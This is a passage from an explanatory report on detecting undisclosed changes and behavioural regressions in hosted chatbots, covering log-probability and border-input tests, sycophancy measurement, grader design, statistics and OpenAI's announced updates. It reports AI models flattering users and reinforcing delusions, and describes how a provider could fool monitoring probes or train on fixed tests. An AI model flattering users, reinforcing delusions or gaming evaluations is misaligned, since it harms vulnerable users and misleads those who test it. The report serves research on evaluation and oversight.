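| Absolute difference | 0.02 | 0.18 |

*S* is (0.02 + 0.18) ÷ 2 = 0.10. Suppose the researcher has three replies from each date and the random fluctuations are much smaller than the shift. There are 20 ways to divide six replies into two groups of three, and only the true division and the same division with the dates swapped give an *S* this large. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, so three replies per date are too few. With ten replies per date there are 184,756 divisions, and the p-value falls to about 0.00001. A researcher who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 3,800 answers from each date to tell 90% from 88%, by the same sample-size formula used for Claude's serving faults.

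To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models by training them further, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by the probability that its statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions 0.878 and the kernel test 0.670. The confidence intervals for the first two overlap, so the evidence that they differ in overall accuracy is weak.

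The difference in cost is much clearer. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with the kernel test and $332 with the algebra questions. These sums pay for one answer to each prompt every hour, so a monitor that needs ten answers from the new version takes about ten hours to collect them.

Few providers allow the method, however. Only 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also restrict access without warning. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token requests impossible there. The requirement did not apply to OpenAI's own API. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the monitoring prompt and keep returning the old reply, though it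 would risk its reputation.

Some changes are also hard to detect from a single token. If a provider shortens answers by making the software stop sooner, the first token can stay the same. LoRA, a form of further training that saves compute by adjusting only a small number of added weights, was harder to detect than ordinary training. In one small model, a single LoRA training step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

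### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months, collecting over 1.7 million replies. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

The researchers compared each 24 hours of replies with the previous 24. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The invented update with an *S* of 0.10 would have gone unnoticed, so the study probably missed many small changes. But nobody could confirm that all 37 flagged changes were real or important. One was probably a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text, because the probabilities stayed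 the same. Two others appeared on both the free and the paid version of an endpoint, so the total may count some events twice.

Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected models with public weights. This is partly because such models made up most of the sample, but they also seem to have changed more often, possibly because hosts choose their own precision and serving software. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, compared with 34 in 31.5 endpoint-years at the other seven providers. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints showed no change in 6.9 endpoint-years, which supports its promise that snapshots stay fixed, at least for large changes. GPT-4o on Azure did show a change.

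In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about changes they had suspected earlier. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The team concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive, but does not report comparing the 37 dates with the providers' changelogs, so the changes remain unexplained and some may have been logged updates.

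### Prompts with two equally likely answers

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin and colleagues detect small changes without log probabilities. They look for "border inputs", prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest score. At a temperature near zero, the software picks among the tied tokens at random, and even a very small change in the model can break the tie.

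The temperature formula shows why this is so sensitive. Suppose two tokens tie and an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, for small changes in almost any direction in the weights, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero if there is a tie. If one token is ahead, the ratio falls to zero, so an ordinary prompt at zero temperature is a very poor detector.

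In theory, two scores should never tie exactly, but computers round them, and small fluctuations in the calculations can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher. To find border inputs, the prompts where this happens, the researcher sends random prompts of about one token, three times each at temperature zero, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Two tries would miss half of the evenly tied prompts, and three miss a quarter. A fourth try would reduce the total number of requests needed only if more than 75% of all prompts were border inputs.

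The researcher then collects 50 reference answers for each of five border inputs, and later three new answers for each. The simplest test raises the alarm if a token appears in one sample and not in the other. With only three new answers this would often be wrong, because three draws from an even tie come out the same a quarter of the time. In practice, therefore, Chauvin and colleagues average the total variation distance over the five prompts:

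TV = ½ Σᵢ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

*pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of answers in the reference sample and the new sample that are token *i*. If the reference is split evenly and the three new answers are all the same, TV is 0.5. If the new answers split two to one, it is 0.17. An unchanged model would reach 0.5 on all five prompts by chance in about one in a thousand checks, while a model whose ties have all broken would reach it in every check.

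On altered versions of nine small open models, the border-input method scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The kernel test scored 0.61 at about the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Testing log probabilities is still slightly more accurate where they are available. Its cost of $0.14 is not directly comparable with $2.20, because it covers one request an hour and the border-input figure covers fifteen.

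Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 78% of them. The method fails on the rest, and it also fails if the provider hides the first tokens, as Amazon Bedrock did with the reasoning of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Border inputs for one model are hardly more likely than other prompts to be border inputs for another, so a researcher may have to search again after each change. Each search costs less than half a cent per endpoint.

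Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days detected eight lasting changes. The statistics could not show why a model had changed, but Together AI's public changelog explained one case. It said that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two other changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had announced that it was redirecting that model to a newer version, so the other two hosts may have done the same, but this is a guess based on similar timing.

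### What an alarm leaves unexplained

None of these tests identifies a cause. Retraining, a new system prompt and a different chip can all shift the same statistic. The pattern of alarms can offer clues, since a shift in every model at one host suggests a change in its serving software, but only the provider can confirm the cause. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of how long fairness audits of hosted models stay valid, repeated its tests over five weeks and found results consistent with a change under an unchanged version name, but could not confirm this. The providers acknowledge in their documents that such changes happen, but they do not date them and did not report one in that period.

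An alarm also doesn't show that a model has become worse. Anthropic's repair of its faulty servers in September 2025 should set off a sensitive detector just as the original faults would. Nor does the size of the statistic show how harmful a change is, because border inputs are chosen to magnify tiny differences. Finding out whether behaviour has become worse requires tests that score the answers.

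Most of the methods also depend on an API, so they miss changes confined to an app, such as OpenAI's August 2026 retuning of GPT-5.6 Sol and the three Claude Code faults of spring 2026. The text-feature test needs only text, so a researcher could apply it to a chatbot's answers. But collecting thousands of answers takes a lot of work, and a provider's terms may forbid automating the collection.

One-token tests can also miss, or fail to explain, changes in how a model behaves in long conversations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. If new weights were responsible, a one-token test might well have detected a change, but it would not have shown what had changed. If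 the cause was software that trims or deletes earlier messages, a one-token prompt would never have triggered it.

Changes that reach only some users are even harder to detect. If a provider assigns 1% of accounts to a new version for an A/B test, a researcher with one account has a 99% chance of seeing only the old one, however many prompts they send. With 20 accounts, the chance that at least one gets the new version is only 18%. If the provider instead routes individual requests at random, sending more prompts helps, but the few responses from the new version are mixed with many from the old one. In early August 2025, a routing error affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, which is less than the smallest share that Dima and colleagues could detect with 22,000 texts in each sample.

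## How to tell whether behaviour has become worse

Researchers have to score a changed model's answers to judge whether it has become worse, and a badly chosen score can show a decline when there is none. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Critics soon traced part of the measured decline to the choice of test questions, though many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating.

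### What the 2023 comparison measured

In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers instead and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On a test made up of primes, the March version therefore gets a high score and the June version a very low one, even if neither is looking for divisors.

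Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two teams probably got different results because their composites differed in difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, including even numbers and multiples of five, at least some of which the March version classified correctly. The June version classified 99.7% of all the numbers as composite, so it no longer distinguished primes even from obvious composites.

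Narayanan and Kapoor also disputed that GPT-4 had lost an ability. A model acquires its capabilities in a long, expensive first round of training that developers don't repeat. Cheaper later rounds mostly change which capabilities it displays. The figures in the paper fit this. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and the June version wrote 4. Without that request, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the gap came from the June version ignoring the instruction. Neither team showed that the June version could still do the task if made to reason.

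The code-writing task had a similar flaw. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of the June answers passed. The code had therefore improved for people who copied it from a chat window, but the change was a serious regression for companies whose software ran the answers directly. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was "very difficult to say" whether the models were improving overall.

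### Designing a test for sycophancy

A test for sycophancy needs some prompts where agreeing with the user would be wrong and some where it would be right. If the user is mistaken in every prompt, a model that always disagrees gets a perfect score, the same flaw as in the all-prime test.

Disputes that other people have already judged are one good source of test cases in which the user is mistaken. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They also compiled 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document. Across 11 models, four closed and seven with public weights, the average model endorsed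 the user's behaviour in 51% of the disputes and 47% of the harmful acts. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed it 48% more often than people did.

The scoring rule must specify how to count vague replies. Cheng and colleagues exclude them by dividing the number of endorsements by the number of replies that clearly endorse or clearly don't. For the median model, the rate on ordinary advice is based on only 885 replies. This method is reasonable for comparing models with people, but it can distort a comparison of versions. Suppose an old version endorses 50 users and criticises 50, and a new one endorses 50, criticises 10 and gives 40 vague replies. The endorsement rate rises from 50% to 83% although the number of endorsements has not changed. Losing 40 honest criticisms may well be a regression, but it is different from an increase in flattery, and testers can distinguish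 the two by counting vague replies separately.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing every update on both a fixed set of prompts and a fresh set. Testers can use the fixed set to compare many updates, but a developer may train on it, either deliberately or because the prompts have spread online. The model can then improve on those prompts without improving on others. Fresh prompts guard against this if the tester gives them to both the old and new versions, which is possible only while the old version is still available.

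Prompts should also cover the subjects where flattery is most common. According to a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions, so a test with few prompts about them could miss most of the problem.

The system's settings matter as much as the prompts. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, even a copy trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan deliberately damaged two small models, so the effect may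 be weaker in commercial updates. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both lowered default reasoning effort, and such a change could expose a fault that was already in the weights. Testers therefore need to try each setting that users get.

Tests that ask single questions miss faults that build up over a conversation. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-5's timing was much better. GPT-4o suggested it mostly near the start, peaking at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so increasingly as the user's state worsened.

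A simulated user who reacts to the replies makes the conversation more realistic but gives the two versions of the model different messages to answer. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises an earlier study's adaptive script as less controlled for this kind of comparison. A fixed script gives both versions identical messages, but by the tenth turn some of those messages may no longer make sense as responses. Running both kinds of script is safest, since a difference that appears with only one may come from the script.

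A test should score what a model does in its reply. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) asked models to rate a user's distress before replying. In the late turns of conversations involving delusions, the models rated it as moderate 88% to 99% of the time, yet often failed to intervene. A test that only checked whether they recognised distress would have passed them.

### Keeping the grader still

A long test needs thousands of judgements, so testers usually have another model grade the replies. Human graders are slower and not clearly more consistent. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, two research assistants' scores for each behaviour had a correlation of only 0.41, and each assistant agreed more closely with a GPT-5 grader than with the other assistant. People still need to check that the grader scores flattery as they would.

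An imperfect grader can be good enough for comparing versions. Suppose it catches a share *s* of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. If the model's true rate of sycophancy is *r*, the measured rate is:

*m* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*r*

With *s* at 90% and *f* at 5%, a model whose true rate rises from 10% to 12% has measured rates of 13.5% and 15.2%. Both are too high, but the difference of 1.7 points is close to the true 2, because *f* raises both measurements by nearly the same amount. If the tester switches to a stricter grader between the two tests, with an *f* of 8%, a model that stayed at 10% would appear to rise from 13.5% to 16.2%, which is a larger increase than the real one in the first example.

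The tester therefore has to freeze the grader, including its instructions, and must not call it through an alias. Kirgis and colleagues used a dated snapshot of GPT-5. A developer can retire a hosted snapshot, so a grader with public weights is safer for a series of tests meant to last years. If the grader has to change, the tester can have the new one regrade saved answers from the old version of the tested model.

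The grader's errors cancel out only if it treats both versions alike. Kaplan notes that the comparison misses any change the grader cannot detect. A new writing style can also alter the error rates, for instance if the grader rates longer answers as more balanced. In Kaplan's experiments, though, most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

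### Counting the answers that changed

Once both versions have answered the same prompts, the simplest comparison is the share of prompts whose outcome differs. Abbas and colleagues define it as:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a prompt, and *g*ₜ(*x*) and *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*) are the outcomes from the old and new versions, such as "sycophantic" or "not sycophantic". In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, 40 answers become sycophantic and 20 stop being sycophantic.

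| | New version sycophantic | New version not sycophantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version sycophantic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Old version not sycophantic | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

*D* is 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6%, but the rate of sycophancy rises by only 2 points, from 10% to 12%. If 20 answers had become sycophantic and 40 had stopped being so, *D* would still be 6%, but the update would be an improvement. *D* also counts excessive praise for a poem the same as praise for stopping a prescribed medicine, and it misses any answer that gets worse without changing category. Abbas and colleagues therefore treat a value above zero as a reason to inspect the prompts whose answers changed, not as a failure.

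In the 2023 comparison, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers to questions from the US medical licensing exam changed between March and June, and accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%. At most 8.2% of the answers can have gone from right to wrong, and at most 4.0% from wrong to right. Any other changes were from one wrong answer to another.

*D* is also above zero for a model that has not changed, since chatbots pick tokens partly by chance. A tester can measure this effect by running the test twice on the old version. When Chen and colleagues did so with an opinion survey, GPT-3.5's answers differed between runs on at most 7% of questions. Between March and June, 27% of its answers changed, far more than chance would produce.

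McNemar's test checks whether the changes lean in one direction. If the update has no effect on sycophancy, each of the 60 changed prompts is equally likely to have gone either way, as in 60 tosses of a coin. With *b* for the prompts that got worse and *c* for those that improved, the statistic is:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = (40 − 20)² ÷ 60 = 6.67

The paired test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A tester who ignored the fact that both versions had answered the same prompts, and compared 10% of 1,000 with 12% of 1,000, would get a p-value of about 0.15 and probably conclude that nothing had changed. This unpaired test treats differences between prompts as noise, even though 940 of the prompts gave the same result both times. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 2-point rise, a tester needs about 1,200 prompts with a paired test, or about 3,800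 for each version with an unpaired one.

The test assumes that the prompts are independent. Kaplan worded each question in six ways to make the results less dependent on phrasing, and treated the six wordings as one unit in the statistics. If the 1,000 prompts in the example were about 167 questions in six wordings each, and the changes for different wordings of a question had a correlation of 0.5, the prompts would carry about as much information as 290 independent ones. The p-value would rise from 0.01 to about 0.17.

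An overall score can also hide a fault by averaging it with other results. In a preliminary run on seven traits, Kaplan found clear shifts in two while the combined score did not change. Scoring each trait separately avoids this, but requires a correction for multiple comparisons, such as Bonferroni's.

### Why user ratings make a poor alarm

Developers already collect millions of ratings, which could help them detect a sycophantic update if people rated sycophantic replies badly. Cheng and colleagues tested how people react to sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight turns.

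Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. Yet the replies gave worse guidance by the study's standard. After the live chats, people who had used the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. These effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

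In the live-chat experiment, sycophancy raised the quality rating by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. If an update made an additional 10% of answers sycophantic, and the effect was the same, the average rating would rise by about 0.05 points. An alarm triggered by falling ratings would therefore miss the change, and the developer might read the result as a success, as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

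Participants in the study stated what they intended to do, but nobody checked whether they came back or apologised. The study compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral version, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the preference for endorsing replies may therefore be a dislike of criticism. This matters little for an alarm, since an update that replaces criticism with praise would raise ratings in either case.

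Asking people whether an answer was fair might not work either, because participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest". Counting compliments would not be enough, since a plain, machine-like reply that endorsed the user distorted judgement as much as a warm one. Ratings are more useful alongside an independent score, such as accuracy. If approval rises after an update while accuracy stays flat, the developer has reason to test for sycophancy before treating the update as an improvement.

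### Comparisons by outside researchers

Several outside teams have tested how successive chatbots treat users who show signs of delusion or distress. SpiralBench, an automated test by Sam Paech, was run on GPT-5 in mid-August 2025, shortly after the model's launch. Kirgis and colleagues repeated 14 of its conversations in early October through the same API alias. In August, harmful behaviours such as escalation outweighed helpful ones such as pushback by about ten to one. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's scores barely differed between the two runs, so a change in the test is an unlikely explanation. One possible cause is the version of GPT-5 Instant that OpenAI released on 3 October to handle distress better.

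The same team found that API results can be a poor guide to the app's behaviour. GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app suggested outside help 40 times as often as the API model that OpenAI offers for studying ChatGPT's behaviour, and showed only about half as much harmful behaviour. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller and reversed, so no fixed correction would convert API scores into app scores. Anthropic gave a similar warning about its 2025 tests of OpenAI's models, which also used the API.

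404 Media reported that researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested five chatbots on a simulated user with growing delusions and published the results on 15 April 2026. According to *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026), a machine-written OECD summary, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini often reinforced the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude were safer. PC Gamer reported that the team called Claude Opus 4.5's interventions "remarkably consistent" as the conversation grew longer. Only GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 share a developer, and many updates separate them. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT two months before the study appeared.

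In a much larger study, Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and scored dozens of models on 14 behaviours. Axios reported in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) that newer models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. Most still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been obvious.

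A new version of a model can be better than the old one in some ways and worse in others. In *DelusionEval* (2026), GPT-4o showed delusion-linked behaviour more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, by 18.4 points (interval 14.6 to 22.2), but it also discouraged self-harm more often (30.0% compared with 16.6%). The result appeared in August 2026, about two years after GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 Turbo in ChatGPT.

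None of these studies caught a regression within days, and most compared model generations instead of successive updates. SpiralBench was fast enough, but a single run after a launch cannot catch a later change, and the follow-up came seven weeks later. A small test would also miss all but large changes. In the app, GPT-5's escalation score averaged 0.28 per turn, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between conversations. With 14 conversations per version, a tester could reliably detect only a rise of about 0.47 or more, which would more than double the score. Detecting a rise of 0.1 would take about 300 conversations per version.

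A script could hold that many conversations in a day through an API, which is more than research assistants could manage by copying messages into the app by hand, as those working for Kirgis and colleagues did. An outside team running a daily automated test could therefore have caught a change as large as GPT-4o's in April 2025 within days, if the API was serving the same version as ChatGPT, but no team is known to have been running such a test.

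### What users' complaints are worth

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. They notice problems early because there are so many of them and they try things that no tester would think of, such as asking for an opinion on a cereal cafe or returning to a session that has been idle for an hour. Some provide evidence, such as the analysis of Claude Code logs that an AMD director posted. Users can also report problems with the app, which API tests do not cover.

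Users who complain about a chatbot are an unrepresentative sample. People who find flattery irritating post screenshots of it, but someone told by a chatbot that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault may see no reason to object. The users whom sycophancy harms most may be the least likely to report it. The number of complaints also depends on how widely a story has spread, so it is a poor measure of how many conversations went wrong.

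Complaints can rise without any update. In 2023, when many users were convinced that GPT-4 had declined, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing flaws that had always been there. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that users had worked out prompts that suited one version, and that a change in behaviour had broken them. Such users are right that something changed, even if the model is no less capable.

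Users may also notice a change and misidentify it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands protested that newer models had "lost their empathy". In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) scored 2,100 replies from GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini to emotionally difficult messages and found no statistically significant difference in empathy. They did not test the full-size models that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so the protesters could still be right about those. The protesters may instead have missed GPT-4o's flattery, since Kirgis and colleagues found less of it in GPT-5.

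An example with invented numbers shows how far to trust a surge of complaints. Suppose a regression occurs in 5% of weeks, and complaints surge in 80% of those weeks and in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 weeks, 40 have both a surge and a regression, and 95 have a surge without a regression, so only about 30% of surges coincide with a regression. Suppose the developer then checks each surge with a test that detects 80% of regressions and gives a false alarm in 5% of cases without one. The test flags about 32 surges with a regression and 5 without, so about 87% of the surges it flags coincide with a regression.

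Complaints are also a good source of new test prompts, but the tester has to run both versions on those prompts again, several times. Users report prompts that the new version answered badly, and some of those bad answers were due to chance. If the tester compares the reported answers with new answers from the old version, the old version will look better even if the two versions are identical. If the new version still scores worse after the reruns, that result applies only to the kind of request that people complained about. Measuring how common the fault is requires a random sample of ordinary conversations.

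## Whether announcing an update makes regressions easier to find

A tester who knows when a chatbot changed can run one large test at the right time instead of repeating it every day. How much testing this saves is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to show that announcements have helped anyone find a real regression sooner. Few regressions are well documented, and those differ in many ways besides whether the update was announced.

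### What an announcement can tell a tester

An announcement can give the date of the change, identify the part of the system that changed, suggest what to test, and provide results for the old and new versions.

If a developer announces the date of an update, a tester can compare a chatbot's scores from before and after it. Without the date, a tester who has scored the chatbot every day for 30 days has to check all 29 places where the scores could be divided, and one of them may show a drop by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 29 comparisons guards against this, but it roughly doubles the amount of data needed to detect a drop of a given size. A less strict correction would be enough, because neighbouring divisions share most of their data, but a tester who knows the date doesn't need one.

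Announcing which component changed keeps testers from looking for the cause of a regression in the wrong place. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in ChatGPT's Chat tab on 7 October 2026, it said that the models behind Work and Codex, its tools for longer tasks and for programming, would stay the same. A programmer whose Codex results got worse that week could rule out the new chat models. On 26 October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in Work and Codex, and said that some subscribers might see Terra at medium effort among Work's default settings in place of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. The announcement let those subscribers find out that they could get a different model without choosing one.

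A description of an update helps testers find regressions only if they can measure what it describes. OpenAI (2026) announced in February that an update to GPT-5.2 Instant "improves response style and quality", which could mean almost anything. It also promised answers that were more "measured and grounded in tone", which is narrower but still hard to score. In August, OpenAI said the retuned GPT-5.6 Sol would correct users where agreement would not help them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.6 Luna as default ChatGPT model* (2026). A tester can check this by making false statements to the old and new versions and counting the corrections.

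If a developer has measured a regression and reported it, outsiders can read the report instead of finding the regression themselves, though they rely on the developer to have chosen the right tests.

### How much testing an announcement saves

Suppose a research group tracks 20 behaviours of a chatbot. Testing each one daily for a year takes 7,300 tests. If the developer announces 12 updates that year and the group tests only after each update, it needs 240 tests.

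The group also wants to keep the chance of any false alarm during the year at 5%. With a Bonferroni correction, each daily test has to meet a significance level of 0.05 ÷ 7,300, or about 0.000007. With 240 tests, the level is about 0.0002. The number of prompts in each test is proportional to:

(*z* + 0.84)²

Here *z* is the number of standard errors a difference must reach to count as a detection, and 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%. The daily tests use a *z* of 4.50 and the tests after updates use 3.71, so each test after an update needs about 27% fewer prompts.

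The figures in the table are for detecting a rise in sycophancy from 10% to 12% when 6% of prompts change outcome. A single paired test at the 5% significance level needs about 1,200 prompts to detect this rise.

| When the group tests | Tests per year | *z* | Prompts per test | Prompts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day, 20 behaviours | 7,300 | 4.50 | 4,300 | 31 million |
| Every week, 20 behaviours | 1,040 | 4.07 | 3,600 | 3.7 million |
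| After 12 announced updates, 20 behaviours | 240 | 3.71 | 3,100 | 740,000 |
| After 12 announced updates, 2 behaviours | 24 | 3.08 | 2,300 | 55,000 |

Announcements reduce the group's work by a factor of about 42. Running fewer tests accounts for a factor of 30, and making each test smaller accounts for a factor of only 1.4. Without announcements, the group could save almost as much work by testing monthly, but it would then find a regression about two weeks late on average. Announcements are mainly useful because they let the group test soon after an update without testing often.

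How much an announcement saves a group depends on how else the group could detect the update. On many APIs, it can watch for changes with border inputs for a few dollars a year and run the expensive behavioural tests only after an alarm. An announcement then saves little beyond the cost of tests run after false alarms. It saves much more on an app such as ChatGPT, where outsiders have no comparably cheap detector. However, a group that tests only after announcements will miss any update the developer doesn't announce.

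The last row of the table applies only if any regression is in one of the two behaviours that the developer mentions. OpenAI emphasised problem-solving when it announced the GPT-4o update in April 2025, so a group that followed the announcement would have run mathematics tests and found an improvement. A safer plan is to test all 20 behaviours but assign half of the 5% false-alarm allowance to the two that the developer mentions. Tests of those two then need about 18% fewer prompts than under an equal split. Tests of the other 18 need only about 7% more, so the group loses little if the regression is among them.

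### The GPT-6 Luna update of 29 October 2026

OpenAI's update to GPT-6 Luna is an unusually complete example of a logged update with a regression, because the company published the bad results itself. Free users had received the model about three weeks before the update. Infobae (2026) dates their access to 7 October, but according to OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes, paying users started getting GPT-6 Sol on that date and free users were to follow from 8 October.

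OpenAI announced the 29 October version as more concise and less flattering. In an addendum to the model's system card, published the same day, it compared this version with the 7 October one. The addendum showed a rise in factual errors on all six measures and lower scores on every health test that Infobae lists. HealthBench is OpenAI's main set of health questions, and three of the other tests are variants of it. The August figures for GPT-5.6 Luna, the previous model for free users, come from *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that month's update.

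| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, 7 October | GPT-6 Luna, 29 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | – | 51.7 | 48.7 |

OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. Under the August formula, an answer of 2,000 characters gets no adjustment, and every 500 characters beyond that lowers the score on the main test by 2.99 points. GPT-6 Luna's average answer shrank from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. If OpenAI used the same formula in October, the score before adjustment fell by 4.5 points, from about 58.5 to 54.0, and a smaller length penalty offset 2.3 points of that drop. The offset is fair if the missing text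 was padding, but if it was useful medical advice, the published drop of 2.2 points understates what users lost.

The comparison with August depends even more on length. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers averaged 1,567 characters, so the "concise" version of GPT-6 Luna still wrote nearly twice as much and had reversed only about a fifth of the increase in length. Between August and the end of October, health scores fell by 5.1 points when adjusted for length but rose from 50.7 to about 54.0 without the adjustment. Both changes are approximate, because OpenAI changes its tests and graders between reports and GPT-6's new interactive elements may have inflated the character count. The comparison between the two October versions is more reliable.

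Infobae does not list the six measures of factual error, and reports that OpenAI showed the results only in a chart, without figures in the text. In August OpenAI also used six measures, which were the share of individual claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim, for each of three sets of prompts. The sets were ordinary conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

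If OpenAI used the same six in October, the increase is more serious than it first appears, because shorter answers should contain fewer errors. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. Cutting the answer by 12%, to 17.6 claims on average, lowers this to 30%. The share of answers with an error can then rise above 33% only if the error rate per claim rises from 2% to more than about 2.3%. The update therefore made the remaining text less accurate, which removing text at random would not have done.

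The evidence from any single health test is weaker. The new version's MentalHealthBench score had a standard error of about 0.97. If the old version's was similar and the two errors were independent, a drop of 3 points has a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for five tests. The case for a real regression depends on the tests agreeing, though they are not fully independent.

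Outsiders could read about the loss of accuracy, but they had to take the reduction in flattery on trust. OpenAI's note gave no comparative results or example conversations for it, according to Infobae, which cites the AI news site Mixed. To check the reduction, outsiders would have needed answers saved from the 7 October version during the three weeks when free users had it. The GPT-6 Luna in Work and Codex is no substitute, since OpenAI describes it as separate from the model in Chat.

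The case is strong evidence for publishing results, but it does not show that an announcement helps outsiders detect regressions. A tester relying on the short description would have measured length and praise, and might well have concluded that the update succeeded.

### What OpenAI's safety reports disclose about updates

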